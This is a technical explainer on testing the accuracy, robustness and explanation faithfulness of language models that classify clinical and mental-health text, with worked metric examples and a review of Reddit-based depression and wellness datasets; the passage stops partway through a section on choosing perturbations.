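# Testing the robustness and explanation faithfulness of language models that classify clinical and mental-health text

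## What stability and faithfulness mean for a clinical text classifier

A clinical text classifier is a program that assigns a label from a fixed list to a piece of writing about someone's health. The writing might be a hospital note, an interview transcript or a forum post, and the label might be a disease, a severity grade or a yes or no. In mental health, researchers often build these programs for screening, to find the few posts among thousands that a professional should read first. The label means only that the text resembles other texts with the same label, so it is not a diagnosis.

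Many evaluations of clinical text classifiers measure only accuracy, but an accurate classifier can lack two other properties that a clinician needs when acting on its label. The first is stability, or robustness, which means that the label stays the same when a patient words the same facts differently. The second is faithfulness, which means that any explanation given with the label reflects what determined that label.

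Take an invented post, which no real user wrote:

> I haven't slept properly since I lost my job. I stopped seeing my friends and nothing feels worth doing.

Its label is "signs of depression". A clinician marks "haven't slept properly", "stopped seeing my friends" and "nothing feels worth doing" as the evidence, which is 11 of the 19 words. The phrases match sleep disturbance, social withdrawal and anhedonia (loss of interest or pleasure). All three are among the twelve symptom categories given to the mental-health professionals who annotated the posts in *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation* (Bolegave and Bhattacharya, 2025). The clinician leaves "lost my job" unmarked because losing a job may help bring on depression but is not a symptom of it.

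### How a model arrives at a label

Three kinds of model do this work, and they produce the label differently.

A fine-tuned encoder is a comparatively small model of the BERT type. It processes the whole passage at once and turns it into a list of numbers. A small classification layer on top converts that list into one score per label. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by dividing exp(score of k) for each label k by the sum of exp(score) over all labels. If the invented post gets a score of 2.0 for "signs of depression" and 0.5 for "no signs", the probabilities are 0.82 and 0.18, and the model outputs the first label.

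Developers take a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it further on labelled examples. *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026) used a typical version of this method on four models: Bio-ClinicalBERT (first trained on clinical notes), MentalBERT and MentalRoBERTa (mental-health posts on Reddit), and RoBERTa-base (general web text). It kept the lower six of the twelve layers fixed, adjusted the upper six, and made at most ten passes through the data.

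A fine-tuned large language model (LLM) often has billions of parameters and normally generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Adjusting every parameter costs too much for most groups, so they use LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of inserted matrices, typically under 1% of the total. The model can then score the classes directly, as an encoder does, or write the label out as text. *From Baselines to Preferences* (Arcan, 2026) compared these two approaches on interview transcripts. It also varied what the model had to write: the label alone, the label with a confidence value, or the label with a reason. The label alone gave the best and steadiest results, and adding a reason gave the worst, though Arcan ran each of those settings only once.

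A prompted LLM gets no further training. It follows written instructions, with either no worked examples (zero-shot) or a few in the prompt (few-shot). This is the easiest approach, but because the model writes its answer as text, it can return something that isn't on the list of labels. An encoder can't fail this way because its classification layer always picks from the list. In *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*, Huynh and Pham (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Luna returned no valid label for 15.1% of the Reddit posts they gave it, while Claude Sonnet 5 returned a valid label every time on the same prompt. They counted an invalid output as an error, which is a cautious way to measure accuracy. A stability test needs its own rule for invalid outputs, because a model that goes from a valid label to none has changed its behaviour without choosing a different class.

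### What explanation each model can give

| Model | Where the label comes from | Explanations available |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned encoder | Scores from a classification layer | Attention weights, attributions, highlighted spans |
| Fine-tuned LLM | Class scores or generated text | The same, plus written reasons if it generates text |
| Prompted LLM | Generated text | Written reasons and quoted spans; attention weights and some attributions only if the developer has released the model's weights |

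Attention weights are numbers in the model that set how much each token draws on every other token, and researchers dispute whether they explain anything. An attribution is a score for each input word that estimates its contribution to the prediction. Some attribution methods need access to the model's internals. Others remove words and measure how the output changes, so they work on any model that can be queried repeatedly. Highlighted spans are the phrases with the highest scores, or the phrases an LLM quotes when a prompt asks for its evidence. A rationale is the words or spans that a person or a model gives as the reason for a label.

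A written reason is the easiest of these to read. For the invented post, an LLM might write that the author describes poor sleep, withdrawal from friends and loss of interest. But that sentence is also generated text, and nothing in how the model generates it guarantees a link to whatever produced the label.

The choice of model therefore limits which tests are possible. Mohammadi, Raff and colleagues (2024) worked with all three kinds of model in *WellDunn* but could not inspect attention in GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, because OpenAI does not expose it.

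### Scoring the labels: F1 and MCC

An evaluator needs to know whether the labels are accurate before testing their stability. Suppose a classifier labels 100 posts, 20 of which show signs of depression.

| | Model: signs | Model: no signs |
|---|---|---|
| **Truth: signs** | 15 (true positives, TP) | 5 (false negatives, FN) |
| **Truth: no signs** | 10 (false positives, FP) | 70 (true negatives, TN) |

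The accuracy in this confusion matrix is 85%, only five percentage points higher than the 80% a program would get by always answering "no signs".

F1 avoids this trap by combining two quantities. Precision is the share of flagged posts that deserve the flag, here 15/25 = 0.60. Recall is the share of deserving posts that the model flags, here 15/20 = 0.75. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.67

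That calculation doesn't use the 70 true negatives, and its result depends on which class counts as positive. If "no signs" is the positive class, F1 becomes 0.90. Many papers therefore report macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, which is 0.78 here.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four cells:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

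The example gives (1,050 − 50) / √(25 × 20 × 80 × 75) = 1,000 / 1,732 = 0.58. A score of 1 means every label is right, 0 means the labels are no better than chance, and −1 means every label is wrong. Swapping the classes doesn't change the score. If a program always gives the same answer, the formula divides by zero, and the score is 0 by convention.

The small models do surprisingly well on these measures. Huynh and Pham tested models on Reddit posts with four labels and reported F1 for the anxiety class. MentalBERT, with 110 million parameters, scored 0.831, and a fine-tuned LLM, Qwen2.5-3B, scored 0.812. Two prompted models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, scored 0.806 and 0.846, but they were tested on a sample of 5,000 of the 9,167 posts in the full test set. Arcan's task was much harder for every model. A BERT encoder reached a macro-F1 of 0.352, and the best LLM with ordinary supervised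 fine-tuning reached 0.340. Further training on preferred and rejected answers, with rebalanced classes, brought an LLM to 0.380.

A classifier can get a good F1 with a method as crude as keyword spotting. In Huynh and Pham's data, 69.3% of the anxiety posts contained "anxiety" or a variant of the word. When they deleted the names of the conditions from all posts, MentalBERT's anxiety F1 fell from 0.831 to 0.702, and Qwen2.5-3B's fell from 0.812 to 0.559. Both models had relied heavily on those names. The invented post names no condition, and Huynh and Pham point out that an early-warning system would most help people who have not yet named theirs.

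### Robustness

Robustness is how consistently a model keeps its prediction when its input changes in ways that should not matter. Testers measure it with perturbations, which are deliberate changes to the input such as a typo, a synonym or a paraphrase. A changed text counts as a meaning-preserving variant once someone has checked that it states the same clinical facts as the original. The flip rate is the share of these variants that the model labels differently from the original.

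One variant of the invented post would be: "I've been sleeping badly ever since I lost my job. I don't see my friends any more, and nothing seems worth the effort." A robust classifier gives it the same label as the original. A second variant reverses the meaning: "I've slept fine since I lost my job. I see my friends most days and plenty still feels worth doing." This one should lose the label. A classifier that still reports signs of depression is insensitive to the change in meaning and therefore not robust.

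The flip rate compares a model's predictions with each other, not with the correct labels. A program that labels every text "signs of depression" has a flip rate of zero, so a flip rate means little without an F1 or MCC score.

The difficult part of the definition is deciding which changes "should not matter". Ferrario, Sedlakova and Trachsel (2024), in *The Role of Humanization and Robustness of Large Language Models*, argue that nobody can decide this without the context. They want any judgement of robustness to allow for how people with depression use language and how that use changes over time. They write about chatbots that support people with depression, but the argument also applies to classifiers. For example, a clinician would object that rewriting "nothing feels worth doing" as "I'm bored" removes a symptom, even though a casual editor might accept the change. A model that changes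 its label after this rewrite may be right to do so.

Some papers use "robustness" in other senses. Mohammadi and colleagues apply it to the effect of changing the training loss, the quantity that a model learns to minimise. When they retrained their encoders with a loss that lets a model decline uncertain cases, BERT's F1 fell from 0.94 to 0.60 in the worst case. This result shows an effect of training, but because the posts stayed the same, it doesn't show whether a paraphrase would flip a label. *MIND* (2026), a study of psychiatric consultation, has a section on "judge robustness", in which it swaps the LLM that grades the outputs.

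### Faithfulness and clinical agreement

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), the standard treatment of explanations, separates two properties that earlier work often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. For clinical text, the useful form of plausibility is clinical agreement, which is the degree to which an explanation matches the evidence or reasoning a clinician would give, regardless of what the model used.

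A classifier can have either property without the other. Suppose two classifiers both label the invented post "signs of depression". One relies on the three symptom phrases, while the other has learned a shortcut and relies on "lost my job".

| | Matches the clinician's evidence | Does not match it |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The model used the three symptom phrases, and the explanation highlights them. | The model used "lost my job", and the explanation highlights "lost my job". |
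| **Unfaithful** | The model used "lost my job", but the explanation highlights the three symptom phrases. | The model used the three symptom phrases, but the explanation highlights "lost my job". |

A faithful explanation that no clinician would endorse is still useful because it can expose a shortcut, such as relying on job loss, before the model flags people who have lost their jobs but sleep well. An unfaithful explanation that matches the clinician's evidence does the most harm because it reassures the reader about a model they should not trust. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point about a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a convincing but false explanation of how the model reached it, which they call possibly the worst case.

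They conclude from the distinction that people should not grade explanations for faithfulness, because a person who already knew how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation. They also conclude that the test should not depend on correct labels or human-marked evidence, because a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction has to show how the model went wrong.

Measuring how well people work with explanations does not show whether the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

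Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be measured by degree, for a given model and task or for a given region of inputs, rather than judged as simply present or absent. Any explanation simplifies the model, so a determined critic can always find an input where the explanation fails. They also acknowledge that the field has no agreed account of what a model's reasoning process is, and they identify three assumptions behind the existing tests. The first is that two models give the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. The second is that a model treats similar inputs alike only if its reasoning on them is similar. The third is that some parts of an input matter more than others and contribute independently, which is the basis for deleting the "important" words to see whether the label changes. All three are open to doubt, and Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse the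 third.

### When "faithfulness" means something else

Some clinical papers follow this usage. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability* (2025), on classifying cancer reports, notes that experts' rationales are plausible by construction but may still be unfaithful to the model. Several mental-health papers use the term differently, and a reader who assumes the meaning given here will misread their results.

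Bolegave and Bhattacharya provide the clearest example of a "faithfulness" score that actually measures clinical agreement. Their score is the share of expert-marked phrases that appear in the model's explanation, and they measured it on 1,017 posts with GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model that based its classification only on "lost my job" but listed the three symptom phrases in its explanation would get a perfect score.

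Other papers call an explanation faithful if it stays within what the text supports. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation*, Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) asked three graduate students to check 359 claims from LLM rationales against interview transcripts. By majority vote, 95.3% of the claims had support in what the patient said and 88.6% drew a correct inference. These results measure invention and error in the rationales, and Kaliosis and colleagues state that their study does not address how the models arrive at their predictions. *Prompts Without Evidence* (2026) likewise scores faithfulness from 1 to 4 by whether an output adds unverified information, and *MIND* uses an LLM judge to score factual consistency and grounding.

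In *Does Rationale Quality Matter?* (2025), two clinical-psychology experts rated rationales partly on whether they were consistent with the label and supported it. A rationale written to fit a label will score well on these criteria whether or not it had any part in producing the label, so a high score does not show that the rationale is faithful.

The quickest way to tell whether researchers measured faithfulness is to check what they compared the explanation with. If they compared it with a clinician's highlights, a rater's opinion or the source text, they measured agreement or grounding. To measure faithfulness, they must compare the explanation with the model's own behaviour, usually by changing something and watching the output. The choice of method also matters. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) treats faithfulness as a family of constructs and recommends scoring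 the same data with at least two methods.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a behavioural test of six LLMs on 150 medical exam questions, so their evidence concerns clinical question answering, not classification. They asked each model to answer and to name the clinical concepts behind its answer, then removed each concept from the question and asked again. They also paraphrased the questions to measure each model's stability. MiniMax-M2.5 and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 scored almost the same on the usual measures, with accuracies of 0.83 and 0.82 and the same answer on 86% of paraphrases. But removing a cited concept changed MiniMax's answer 13% of the time and DeepSeek's 33% of the time. The rate across all six models was 23.3%.

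That percentage probably understates how much the models relied on the concepts they cited. If a classifier needs any two of the three symptoms in the invented post, removing one does not change the label, even though the classifier used all three. This redundancy cannot easily explain the gap between MiniMax and DeepSeek, though, because both answered the same questions. The gap was also not apparent from the models' accuracy or stability.

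## Choosing the data, the labels and the models to compare

Every test described so far starts from a labelled text. If the label is wrong, or clinicians would disagree about it, a model that changes its answer after a paraphrase may not have made a mistake. An evaluator therefore has to check the labels before testing the models.

In a good test set, the labels match something clinicians assess, such as a symptom in the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. People with clinical training have marked the words that justify each label, and the publishers report how closely they agreed. The texts are similar in length and source to those the classifier will process in practice, and a similar proportion should be flagged. None of the public sets described here meets all of these conditions, so an evaluator has to decide which weakness matters least for their test.

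### Agreement between annotators

When one label is much more common than the other, two people will often agree by luck. Researchers therefore report kappa, a statistic that discounts the luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two clinicians each label 20 of 100 posts "signs of depression" and agree on 90 posts. If they had assigned labels at random at those rates, they would be expected to agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68 of the posts. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two annotators, is then (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa can be used for more than two annotators.

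A low kappa limits what a stability test can establish. If three clinicians split two to one on a post, a model that switches between their two labels after a light paraphrase is still giving an answer that at least one clinician gave. If a dataset includes each annotator's labels, an evaluator can report the flip rate separately for posts on which all annotators agreed.

### Public sets with marked evidence

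Most of these datasets contain social media posts, mainly from Reddit, where people write about their mental health anonymously. *WellXplain* (Garg, 2023) sorts short posts by "wellness dimension", an idea that goes back to Halbert Dunn's 1959 work. Bolegave and Bhattacharya's dataset has symptom labels, as does *ReDSM5* (Bao, Pérez and Parapar, 2025), which is built around the nine DSM-5 symptoms of a major depressive episode. *An Annotated Dataset for Explainable Interpersonal Risk Factors of Mental Disturbance* (2023) covers the feelings of not belonging and of being a burden to others, which a psychological theory links to suicide.

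| Set | Posts | Labels | Who marked the evidence | Agreement on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WellXplain (Garg) | 3,092 | One of four wellness dimensions | Three postgraduate students, jointly | κ = 0.74 |
| Bolegave and Bhattacharya | 1,017 | Any of 12 depression symptoms | Clinical psychologists and other licensed professionals | None reported |
| ReDSM5 (Bao and colleagues) | 1,484 | Any of nine depression symptoms, by sentence | One licensed psychologist | None, as one person set the final labels |
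| *An Annotated Dataset for Explainable Interpersonal Risk Factors of Mental Disturbance* | 3,522 | Two risk factors, each present or absent | Trained annotators, as a group | κ = 0.79 and 0.82 |

*MULTIWD*, by Garg, Liu and colleagues, is a companion set to WellXplain but has no marked evidence. To mark every wellness dimension present in a post, it gives each of its 3,281 Reddit posts six yes-or-no labels: physical, intellectual, vocational, social, spiritual and emotional. WellXplain allows only one label per post. After a pilot on 40 posts showed heavy overlap, Garg's experts merged the six dimensions into four (physical; intellectual and vocational; social; spiritual and emotional) and told the annotators to choose the post's main focus. Under these rules, a post about a tedious nine-to-five job and persistent anxiety counts as "intellectual and vocational".

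In the invented post from the previous section, the writer sleeps badly (physical), has lost a job (vocational), avoids friends (social) and finds nothing worth doing (spiritual and emotional). MultiWD could record all of these, but a WellXplain annotator would have to pick one, and a paraphrase that slightly shifts the emphasis could reasonably change that choice. The phrase "lost my job" is also legitimate evidence for a wellness classifier but an easy shortcut for a depression classifier. *Holistix* (Shakeel, Ahmad and Saxena, 2025) went back to six dimensions. No wellness label records whether a person is depressed, so a good score on any of these datasets is weak evidence that a model can screen for depression.

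Agreement about the evidence needs a closer look than agreement about the label. In WellXplain, the three students chose the spans together, and three experts then agreed or disagreed with each choice. The resulting kappa of 0.87 measures how consistently the experts judged the students' spans. Without those spans, the experts might have marked different words. Agreement also depends on the answer options. In the set on interpersonal risk factors, agreement on the spans for not belonging was 82.2% when annotators could only agree or disagree, and 76.4% when they could choose between strong and weak versions of each answer. For feeling like a burden, it fell from 89.3% to 81.3%.

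The two depression sets are closer to a screening tool's task. Bolegave and Bhattacharya told their annotators to mark the shortest span that captured the complete expression of a symptom, which suits tests that delete words. The posts in their set average 91 words and 2.4 symptoms. Suicidal thoughts or self-harm appear in 56.5% of the posts, but only 3.4% (about 35 posts) mention appetite and 2% (about 20) mention sensitivity to rejection, too few for a reliable flip rate on either symptom. Bolegave and Bhattacharya chose posts that showed distress or self-disclosure, so the set is also poorly suited to measuring false alarms on ordinary writing.

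Bao and colleagues built ReDSM5 from *DepreSym* (2023), a collection of sentences labelled for the 21 symptoms of the Beck Depression Inventory, a self-report questionnaire. They rebuilt the full posts and asked a psychologist to mark the sentences that supported or contradicted each DSM-5 symptom and give a short reason for each. The psychologist could see the earlier labels, which may have influenced the new ones. ReDSM5 includes 392 posts without any DSM-5 symptom, so it can be used to test for false alarms. Its posts average 295 words, and the longest has 6,990. Social withdrawal is one of Bolegave and Bhattacharya's twelve symptoms but not one of ReDSM5's nine, so "stopped seeing my friends" would be evidence in their set but might not be in ReDSM5.

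The CLPsych shared tasks, in which research teams compete on the same mental-health data, are another source of expert evidence. *Psychological Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) describes the 2024 task. Teams received posts from a Reddit forum on suicide with a risk level already assigned (low, moderate or high), and had to find the passages that justified it. Experts had highlighted passages and written summaries for comparison. The task is suited to testing how well a model finds evidence, but it does not test classification because the organisers supplied the label.

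Psychiatric notes are much harder to obtain than posts, and the available datasets can be tiny. *The Point of View of a Sentiment* (Valentine, Lepow and colleagues, 2024) uses 39 sentences about patients from the records of a New York health system. Ten physicians and ten non-physicians labelled each sentence negative, neutral or positive. Fleiss' kappa across all 20 raters was only 0.32, but the two groups' majority labels matched on 80% of the sentences because a majority vote hides disagreement within each group. The physicians also labelled more sentences neutral (54% against 44%). An evaluator using text like this has to decide whose labels count as correct. Sentiment is also very different from a diagnosis or a symptom.

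### How labels mislead

A dataset can have a high kappa and still reward a model for the wrong thing. Some datasets label all of a user's posts with a diagnosis the user has announced online. The diagnosis is unconfirmed, and people who announce one may write differently from people who don't. The label also describes the user rather than the post, so a post about football can be labelled "depression". If a model changes its answer on that post, the change doesn't show how well it handles symptoms. *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* (2026) uses self-reported diagnoses of ADHD and autism to define its groups of users, which may be good enough for describing a population but would be a weak basis for testing a classifier on individual posts.

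Selecting posts by keyword causes a related problem. R, Ahmed and O'Connor (2026), in *AI as the Interpreter for Identifying Root Causes and Emotional Themes*, used a set of 800 Reddit posts, 200 for each of four causes of distress: drugs and alcohol, early life, personality, and trauma and stress. The team that built the set found candidate posts partly through keywords and removed any post with more than one competing cause. Cohen's kappa was 0.869, the highest agreement on labels in this section. Removing difficult posts probably raised that agreement, but a deployed classifier would still have to label such posts. The keywords also give a model a shortcut to the label, much as the names of conditions did in Huynh and Pham's anxiety data.

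Negative examples can also differ from positive ones in topic. When Bao and colleagues compared the vocabulary of their posts, those without symptoms featured words from gaming, fandom and hobbies, while those with symptoms featured "feel", "life" and "want". A model could separate many of these posts by topic without recognising any symptoms. An easy check is to train a simple word-counting model on the same data. On ReDSM5, such a model reached a micro-F1 (F1 calculated from the pooled counts of all symptoms) of 0.39, against 0.51 for BERT, so individual words account for much of BERT's score.

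Marked evidence is more useful when it separates symptoms from their causes and effects. In *Reliability Analysis of Psychological Concept Extraction and Classification in User-Penned Text*, Garg, Sathvik and colleagues (2024) distinguished words in posts that signal low self-esteem from words for what triggered the distress and what followed from it. They concluded that models should rely less on the words for triggers and consequences.

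#### Transfer between platforms

A model can also learn writing habits specific to one platform. Mohammadi and colleagues cite *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?* (Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze, 2020) on the difficulty such models have outside their training data. MultiWD and WellXplain can't be used together to test for this problem, because both come from the same two Reddit forums, r/depression and r/SuicideWatch.

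*Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* trained a symptom classifier on Reddit sentences from ReDSM5 and ran it on tweets. It argues that training on single sentences may reduce the mismatch between platforms, since a Reddit sentence is closer in length to a tweet than a whole Reddit post is. This is plausible for length, but it doesn't address differences in slang or in who uses each site. The classifier was also trained only on sentences that contain a symptom, because an earlier filter was supposed to remove everything else. It therefore had no symptom-free training examples to prepare it for irrelevant tweets that get past the filter. A proper transfer test needs posts from the new platform, labelled under the same definitions.

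#### Test posts seen in training

If a model was trained on text from a test post, its score on that post partly measures memory. *Candidate Generation and Definition-Guided Verification for Sentence-Level Depression Symptom Recognition* (2026) points out that a random split of ReDSM5's sentences can put sentences from one post in both the training set and the test set. The study kept all sentences from each post in the same set, which gave 1,163 sentences for training, 280 for validation and 324 for testing. Some ReDSM5 sentences also recur word for word, so an evaluator should remove duplicates first.

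WellXplain may not allow this remedy. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, its creators protected users' privacy by breaking posts into sentences and short paragraphs, labelling the pieces independently and shuffling them. Without a record of which pieces came from the same post, researchers can't be sure that a random split keeps them in the same set.

The posts may also be in an LLM's pretraining data, since developers collect text from the public web. The GPT-4 version in WellDunn was trained on data up to September 2021, before the WellXplain paper appeared, so that data may include the original posts but probably not their labels. The training data of models released in 2026 could include both, because Garg put the dataset on GitHub. This can affect measured stability as well as accuracy. If a model has memorised the label of an original post but not of its paraphrase, its flip rate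 will partly reflect the loss of the memorised wording. Using recent posts or private notes reduces this risk.

### The WellDunn comparison

WellDunn illustrates how the choice of data and models shapes a result. Mohammadi and colleagues fine-tuned seven encoders on MultiWD and WellXplain. Four were general-purpose models (BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and ERNIE), and three had further pretraining on clinical or mental-health text (ClinicalBERT, PsychBERT and MentalBERT). On WellXplain, they also fine-tuned two LLMs, LLaMA and MedAlpaca, and prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They trained the encoders on 80% of each dataset for five epochs, with three random seeds.

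| Model on WellXplain | Method | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Fine-tuned encoder | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| BERT | Fine-tuned encoder | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| XLNet | Fine-tuned encoder | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| ERNIE | Fine-tuned encoder | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| MentalBERT | Fine-tuned encoder, mental-health text | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| PsychBERT | Fine-tuned encoder, mental-health text | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| ClinicalBERT | Fine-tuned encoder, clinical text | 0.78 | 0.80 |
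| MedAlpaca (7 billion parameters) | Fine-tuned LLM, medical text | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| LLaMA (3 billion parameters) | Fine-tuned LLM | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4, 5-shot | Prompted LLM | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4, no examples | Prompted LLM | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4, 40-shot | Prompted LLM | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | Prompted LLM | 0.39 | 0.34 |

Training RoBERTa with the loss that permits abstention raised its MCC to 0.81. GPT-4's scores come from 400 randomly chosen posts rather than the encoders' test set, but the gap of 0.26 between RoBERTa and the best GPT-4 setting is too large for the sample to explain.

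The "5-shot" label is misleading because Mohammadi and colleagues gave GPT-4 five examples for each of the four classes, 20 in all. Adding more examples did not help, with MCC at 0.48, 0.50 and 0.49 in the 10-, 15- and 20-shot settings. Accuracy ranged from 0.57 to 0.63 across the settings from 5 to 20, but these differences could be noise, because an accuracy near 0.6 on 400 posts has a 95% margin of about five percentage points either way. The fall in accuracy to 0.49 in the 40-shot setting is less likely to be noise. GPT-3.5 gained nothing from examples in any setting.

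Mohammadi and colleagues attribute GPT-4's weakness to a lack of knowledge about the wellness dimensions. WellXplain's rules suggest a more specific reason. The encoders learned from about 2,470 labelled posts how the annotators settled difficult cases, such as choosing "vocational" for the bored and anxious office worker, while GPT-4 had 20 examples in its best-performing setup. Some of the gap therefore reflects familiarity with one team's conventions, which helps on this test but may be useless in a clinic.

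Medical or mental-health pretraining made no consistent difference. On WellXplain, the three specialised encoders matched RoBERTa's MCC under the ordinary loss. On MultiWD with six labels, they reached F1 scores of 0.87 to 0.89, behind BERT and RoBERTa at 0.94. When the researchers merged the six labels into four, ClinicalBERT and PsychBERT scored 0.98, ahead of RoBERTa (0.97) and BERT (0.96). The LLM comparison is less informative because the two models differ in much more than medical training. The "LLaMA" was Orca Mini, a 3-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions, while MedAlpaca has 7 billion parameters and a different base.

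The settings also cause a problem for anyone reusing these models in a stability test. Most of them, including BERT and RoBERTa, had a maximum input length of 64 tokens, while ERNIE and ClinicalBERT had 256. Mohammadi and colleagues give average post lengths of 112 words for WellXplain and 632 for MultiWD. But Garg counts 72,813 words in WellXplain's 3,092 posts, or about 24 per post, so the 112 may be a count of characters. If the 632 is too, a typical MultiWD post has about 130 words, and a 64-token limit still cuts off around half of it. Paraphrasing the missing half could never change the label, so the model would look stable even though it never received the changed text.

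### Whether fine-tuned encoders still lead

WellDunn's result was typical of its period. In *Towards Interpretable Mental Health Analysis with Large Language Models*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023) compared fine-tuned encoders with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) on six classification datasets. The scores below are weighted F1, the average of each class's F1 weighted by class size. For the last column, they prompted ChatGPT to consider the emotions in the post and explain its answer step by step, and gave it one expert-written example per class.

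| Set and task | Best encoder | ChatGPT, no examples | ChatGPT, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression_Reddit, depression | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| CLPsych 2015, depression | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Dreaddit, stress | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| T-SID, several conditions | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| SAD, causes of stress | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| CAMS, causes of depression or suicidality | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.46 |

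An encoder scored highest in every comparison, but when the prompt included examples, its lead ranged from 0.02 on CAMS to 0.45 on T-SID, which consists mostly of short Twitter posts. The gap varies so much that it probably depends on the labels as much as on the models. On Depression_Reddit, even fastText, a simple model that averages word vectors, scored 0.84 and beat ChatGPT prompted without examples. Specialised pretraining again had inconsistent effects. MentalRoBERTa beat RoBERTa by 0.11 on CAMS but lost to it by 0.01 on Depression_Reddit.

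Evidence from 2025 and 2026 no longer supports a general rule that encoders outperform prompted models. In the most direct test, by Huynh and Pham, a prompted Claude Sonnet 5 finished slightly ahead of a fine-tuned MentalBERT on anxiety posts. The margin is too small to establish which is better, but the encoder did not have the large lead seen in 2023. It is unclear whether the gap has also closed on WellXplain, because that comparison used a June 2023 version of GPT-4. Rerunning it with a current model and the annotators' rules in the prompt would show how much of the old gap came from conventions that GPT-4 was not given.

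Other recent comparisons used LLMs that had also been fine-tuned, so they address a different question. In Bao and colleagues' comparison on ReDSM5, a small fine-tuned LLM, Llama 3.2 1B, reached a micro-F1 of 0.54, against BERT's 0.51. The gap in macro-F1 was wider, at 0.49 against 0.36, so the LLM's advantage was largely on the rarer symptoms. Arcan's LLMs, by contrast, outperformed BERT only after extra training.

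Prompting has the clearest advantage over fine-tuning when labels are scarce. On the physicians' reading of the psychiatric notes, Valentine and colleagues obtained an F1 of 0.93 from a prompted GPT-3.5 and 0.77 from the best fine-tuned encoder. But the encoder was trained on at most 39 sentences, and the test set had 15, so misclassifying one sentence lowered accuracy by almost seven percentage points.

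Anyone comparing models should run them all on the same posts and count the posts on which exactly one model is right. R and colleagues did this with two trained models, Google's AutoML and a tuned PaLM 2, on 50 unseen posts. PaLM 2 matched the human consensus on 40 posts and AutoML on 34. PaLM 2 alone was right on 12 posts and AutoML alone on 6. McNemar's test, which uses only those 18 posts, gives χ² = (|12 − 6| − 1)² / 18 = 1.39 and p = 0.24, so PaLM 2's lead of 12 percentage points could easily be chance. With 150 posts and the same proportions, χ² would be 5.35 and p about 0.02.

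## Rewriting clinical text without changing its meaning

An LLM can write ten versions of a post for a stability test in seconds. Checking that they keep the clinical facts takes far more work, but the flip rate is meaningless without that check.

### Kinds of edit

Evaluators' edits range from mistyping one letter to rewriting the whole passage. Even the smallest edits can change a clinical fact.

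| Edit | Example, mostly from the invented post | How it can change the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | "nothing fels worth doing" | A slip can produce a different word, such as "now" for "not" |
| Homophone | "sense I lost my job" | The new word can replace a clinical term |
| Deleted word | "I haven't slept since I lost my job" | Poor sleep becomes no sleep |
| Synonym | "I quit seeing my friends" | A near-synonym can be milder or stronger |
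| Abbreviation | In a hospital note, "SI" for "suicidal ideation" | "SI" can also mean "sacroiliac" |
| Reordering | The second sentence moves to the front | The order of events can become unclear |
| Paraphrase | "I've been sleeping badly ever since I lost my job" | Details can disappear or creep in |
| Tone | "I haven't slept properly since I lost my stupid job" | The writer now sounds angry |
| Demographic detail | "I'm a 50-year-old man" at the start | Age or sex can matter to the diagnosis |

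Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, removed 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in health texts. In their worked example, a question about a patient's "scleral icterus" (yellowing of the whites of the eyes) loses the word "icterus", so it no longer names the sign it asks about. Deletions like this are a useful test of how a model performs when information is missing, but the results should not be counted in a flip rate.

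The amount of noise matters too. Joshi and colleagues set their typo levels at 10%, 30% and 50% of characters. They also cite an estimate that about 14% of health search queries contain a typo, so even their lowest level is probably much messier than ordinary writing. Few people could read text at the highest level. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026), a set of mental-health tests for LLMs, also uses three intensities for its edits to characters, words and sentences. An evaluator using such a scheme should read some texts at each level and drop any level at which a clinician could no longer recover the facts.

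Back-translation, an older way to paraphrase text, uses software to translate it into another language and back. *Evaluating Document-Tuned Transformer Representations for Person-level Mental Health Assessment* (2026) used back-translation alongside deletions, typos and synonyms.

### Random, realistic and adversarial changes

What a test measures also depends on how the evaluator chooses the edits. To add random noise, such as the typos Joshi and colleagues used, software edits the text at a fixed rate, regardless of who wrote it or how the model responds. This measures the model's average sensitivity to damaged text.

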